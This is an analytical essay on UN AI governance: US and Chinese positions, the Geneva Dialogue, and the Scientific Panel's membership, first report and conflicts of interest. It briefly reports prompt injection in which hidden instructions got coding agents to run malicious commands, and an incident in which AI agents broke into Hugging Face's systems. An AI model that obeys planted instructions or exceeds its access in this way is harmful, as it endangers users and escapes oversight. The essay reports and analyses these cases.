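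Meanwhile, China is setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The participants whom Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and thought the event was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than the government had through diplomacy.

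The US government distrusts the UN process partly because China is enthusiastic about it. But staying out gives China more room to shape the process, and CSIS describes a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The US also has less chance of softening what the UN produces if it treats the whole process as illegitimate.

### Whether the text supports the objection

Lovelace told the Assembly that the UN should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" advanced technologies or "dictate" AI governance. As a description of the two bodies' current powers, this objection is wrong, because the resolution gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue the power to do any of these things. The US itself had called the Panel non-binding in August.

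The US objection is more reasonable as a prediction, because the US is right that many governments want more than the resolution gives them. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world must build "coherent global regulatory frameworks". He was speaking mainly about military uses, which resolution 79/325 excludes, but Panama called in the same debate for an international regulatory framework for AI in general. The Group of 77 had sought negotiated outcomes from the Dialogue and may try again.

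Their opportunity is the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. He says governments could renew the two bodies as they are, add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, open talks on a legally binding agreement, or decide that the bodies are ineffective and close them.

The US could lose a vote on any of these, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. But a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. American companies would have to follow its rules in those countries, whose governments can already regulate them under national law, as the EU does with its AI Act. The risk to the US is therefore mostly political. Many governments could use a UN text as a common model for rules that Washington dislikes, including some governments that would not have written rules of their own.

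### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave both sides some evidence of how the forum works. Its Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In their summary, they reported that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

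Sources differ on attendance. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170. According to the Co-Chairs' summary, which is the best source, roughly 30 of the UN's 193 members sent nobody, though more governments came to Geneva than had voted on the Panel in February.

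The programme covered four themes listed by the United Nations (2026): AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The Co-Chairs had spent six months consulting on these themes and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share.

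Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in this consultation, while most of the others put safety first. The governments' main concern was the shortage of skills and infrastructure that Kratsios had described in India, which does not fit his picture of a forum dominated by fear. The results also show that the forum has to reconcile two agendas even when the US is not involved. A government that cannot yet run advanced models may see testing them as a problem for later, but a safety researcher may think it dangerous to widen access without testing.

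Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI. He proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The Co-Chairs' conclusions were more cautious. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
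- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on this together.

Few governments would object to any of the four areas, except perhaps the United States to the last. None of them settles who should pay for computing power or what a developer should have to prove before releasing a model. Safety was the top priority of most non-governmental groups and had its own theme on the programme, but is not one of the four. The four areas are only the Co-Chairs' reading of the discussion.

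Participants in the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about how much this mattered. Some saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and the next steps unclear.

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, were more critical. They praised the open consultation but said that speakers rarely identified the companies or governments responsible for the harms under discussion. They argued that researchers had already documented many of those harms, so another forum for discussing them was not enough. They want mandatory disclosure by AI companies and enforceable limits. Their complaint is almost the opposite of the American one and is more accurate about the Dialogue's current powers. But meeting their demands would give the UN much of the authority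 the US fears.

### Preparations for New York

Tammsaar described the Dialogue as a three-phase process ending with the summary and follow-up. At a meeting in Geneva straight after the Dialogue, he and López said the work ahead included capacity-building, greater regional involvement and lasting institutional arrangements. Civil society groups at the same meeting asked for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda and use written submissions. Aneja and Gupta proposed regular regional meetings with their own resources and a say in the Dialogue's priorities, so that the UN would hear from people in the places where they live with AI systems, not only from those who travel to Geneva or New York.

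Before its next annual report, the Panel plans to publish shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance measures work. The last of these could be particularly useful to governments when they meet in New York in May 2027 to seek common understandings. The UN will have a new Secretary-General by then, as Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026.

Participants in the July discussion doubted the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the US and China cooperated on specific issues. They suggested cooperating on responding to incidents involving openly released models and on reporting AI risks that could spread through the financial system. Both issues are narrow enough to discuss without settling who governs AI, and closer to the practical cooperation between states that Kratsios says he prefers.

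The United States has already said that common understandings are unnecessary. It can argue for modest wording in the New York consultations or withhold its agreement there. If it stays away, the other governments can send the high-level review a text it did not help write.

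## Whether the Panel is independent and credible

Governments that disagree about the UN's role in AI could still use the Panel's work if they trusted the people who produce it.

### Who the members are

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. In the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had independently reviewed the candidates. All three belong to the UN system and, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, also staff the Panel's secretariat. Reviewers judged expertise first, and the final choice also followed the resolution's other criteria. Neither page describes how the 2,600 applicants were narrowed to 40, so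 the American complaint about transparency has some basis.

The Panel's 19 women and 21 men hold 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. IISD reports that their terms run until 11 February 2029. Most work at universities or research institutes, but the biographies in the Panel's *Panel Members* show that five work for very large companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov, the nominee Ukraine objected to, is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Several others founded smaller technology firms. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

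The Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Both are also campaigners of a kind. Bengio has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Ressa has said the world is living through an "information Armageddon".

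The Panel is fairly balanced by nationality, with roughly half its members from developing countries and eight from Africa, but its members' workplaces are concentrated more in rich countries. At least eight members hold posts at American universities, although only two of them count as American under the nationality limit. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most that the affiliation limit allows. Of the eight African members, Adji Bousso Dieng works in the United States, Mennatallah El-Assady in Switzerland and Rita Orji in Canada, while Tegawendé Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso but is a professor in Luxembourg.

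So the complaint that the Panel draws too heavily on rich countries has some merit, even if its members' nationalities suggest otherwise. Ressa answered that many members are "hybrid", like her, and move between countries, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the June session with the General Assembly. An engineer from Senegal who works at Princeton has not forgotten Senegal, but she may know less about what a Senegalese ministry can afford this year than someone who works with one.

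### The comparison with the climate panel

Governments agree on the outline of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and later approve its summary line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI Panel reports every year, and according to the FAQ its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

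This keeps governments from bargaining to trim inconvenient sentences from the Panel's reports. But a government that has approved an IPCC summary line by line cannot easily disown it afterwards, whereas no state has committed itself to anything the Panel writes.

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies linking science and policy need to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that they lose authority when nobody maintains that balance. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and the preparation of reports. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency.

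The members can therefore write their own rules, but they cannot answer critics by pointing to procedures that governments accepted in advance. They have to show that their own procedures are sound. Oweke also recalls that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now coordinates it.

At the June session, Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. The Panel Co-Chairs described their working methods at some length but answered neither question in the meeting. After the report came out, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) still found no clear account of how the Panel selects priorities, weighs evidence or settles disagreements. In October, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment.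 We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) still criticized the Panel's "structural opacity".

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The members had four months between their first meeting and publication on 1 July. They formed seven working groups, joined them according to their ranked preferences, and gave everyone access to every group's drafts and meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, they added a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. Bengio told the Assembly that most members attended two or three meetings a week.

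The Panel called its report preliminary because of the short deadline. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

Each member could sign off on the final text or refuse, but nobody could veto the majority view. Any refusal would have appeared at the end of the report. Bengio said that nobody refused. Ressa called the text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said that reaching consensus among 40 people had pushed it towards the centre.

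The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the published version as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues think this obscures disagreements that the Panel has a mandate to document. They are right that readers cannot tell which passages the members disagreed on. However, the report does present conflicting studies side by side, particularly on jobs and economic growth, so their criticism applies more to disagreements among members than to those in the research.

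### What the report found

The working groups' subjects became the seven areas of the report. These are some of the main findings in each:

- **AI science:** One study found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months.
- **Science, health, education and agriculture:** In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved results in practice exercises by 48% and a tutoring version that gave hints by 127%. Pupils who had used the standard chatbot later underperformed in an assessment.
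- **The economy:** Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.
- **Security and the environment:** Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.
- **Human rights, information and democracy:** Further training of a finished language model made it up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.
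- **Culture and child safety:** An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. More than 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved.
- **Governance:** More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work in practice.

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Most governments, including many in advanced economies, cannot assess the most capable models themselves.

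The Panel's central argument is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make costly decisions, but by the time researchers have gathered it, the moment to act may have passed. If they act early, they may guard against a harm that never comes. Bengio told the Assembly that studies take months or years, while companies release the technology without waiting. He suggested taking more precaution where the possible damage is greater. That is ordinary risk management, although it doesn't settle how much precaution to take against a speculative danger.

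The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, had already used the same term for this idea. Ressa said the Panel had relied on that report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Drawing on a large existing review made sense with so little time, but agreement between the two reports is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The text also shows signs of haste. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter limits the claim to the United States, where roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The Panel also refers to "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but acknowledges in a later case study that experts dispute AI's role in such cases. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to grade its confidence in each finding, which would probably have exposed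 the second inconsistency.

Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the Panel's priorities is less convincing. They say the report emphasises advanced models and catastrophic risk, matching the research interests of some prominent members, and gives less attention to existing harms and inequalities. The official summary does lead with the warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. But the chapters on languages, unequal capacity, human rights and children take up more space than those on agents and security. They also object that the Panel relies on evidence from developers or people close to them, and cite the doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. That measurement comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that does not build AI models.

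### Whether it makes recommendations

The resolution rules out prescriptive reports. China nevertheless asked in June for "actionable" recommendations, while India and Switzerland warned the Panel not to prescribe policy. Bengio said the Panel makes no recommendations, because they would quickly politicise it. A few minutes later Ressa put it more loosely, saying "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

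The report contains no list of recommendations, and the Panel hedges many of its proposals with "may". For example, it says that a global fund for AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries pool resources. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* presents the fund as the Panel's own proposal and criticises it as inadequate, which makes the Panel's passage sound firmer than it is.

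A small part of the report does prescribe policy, and opponents can quote it. The Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems that persuade people. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. A government that rejects the UN's role in AI, as the United States does, could fairly ask what research supports that judgement.

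### The first thematic brief

On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident earlier in the summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel put this event ahead of its planned subjects, producing the kind of rapid assessment between annual reports that the European Union had asked about in June.

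Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object to the Panel's choice of case and to how it explained the case. They argue that the brief turned a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight into a technical problem of misaligned models. They also criticise the brief for describing agents in human terms, such as saying that some "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticises the July report on similar grounds and connects the problem to Bengio's concern with existential risk.

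The objection to the language is reasonable, because an agent's text is uncertain evidence of why it acted. The charge that the Panel hides corporate responsibility is less convincing. In the passages Tucker and colleagues quote, the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discusses civil liability as a way to make companies bear the costs of unsafe activity. It also raises difficulties with liability, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. A company can be negligent and its model misaligned at the same time. To decide what counts as reasonable care, courts will need to know what the technical safeguards could have prevented.

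### Employers, donors and disclosure

The five members who work at very large companies have the clearest possible conflict of interest, because their employers build, sell or use the technology the members assess. The European Union asked about such ties in June, and Pakistan wanted safeguards because large technology companies play a big part in AI research.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* set out a stricter design, which would have limited the main expert committee to people with no direct ties to industry or government and allowed up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group. The restriction on the main committee would have kept out all five, and probably also Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The Panel would have lost people who know how companies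 develop and test their models, and much of that information is never published.

The July report shows little sign that industry softened it. The Panel wrote that "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill" and called for outside assessment like that in the drug and aviation industries. It also warned that concentrated AI capacity could lead companies to capture their regulators. Industry could still have influenced smaller points or what the members left out.

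The report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind help. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. But the resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, and a list of names barely meets that requirement. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for retreats, so the Panel depends on voluntary support from some of the states it advises. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the money so that no donor can be linked to a particular piece of work.

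The critics disclosed their own ties. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

The most serious allegation came on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. Such ties should be public because they could give a donor a reason to care how the Panel describes a company, but they do not show that a donor changed a finding. Four days before the article appeared, the Panel had published a brief about a serious security failure at OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the Panel was protecting the company.

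Ressa had set out the Panel's safeguards in June. Besides the declarations of interest that the resolution requires, the Panel has confidentiality arrangements, limits the roles of support staff and lets few people see its meetings and documents. She said members openly raise concerns about undue influence with one another. These measures may work well, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. She did not mention any rule on when members must step aside, and the resolution does not contain one.

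Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The Panel could therefore keep its declarations confidential and still meet the IPCC's standard, but only if it had a known reviewer. Tucker and colleagues want full publication as well as a standing committee with rules on recusal. The committee could take time to negotiate, but members could publish their own declarations before the next annual report, which is due for the New York Dialogue according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.
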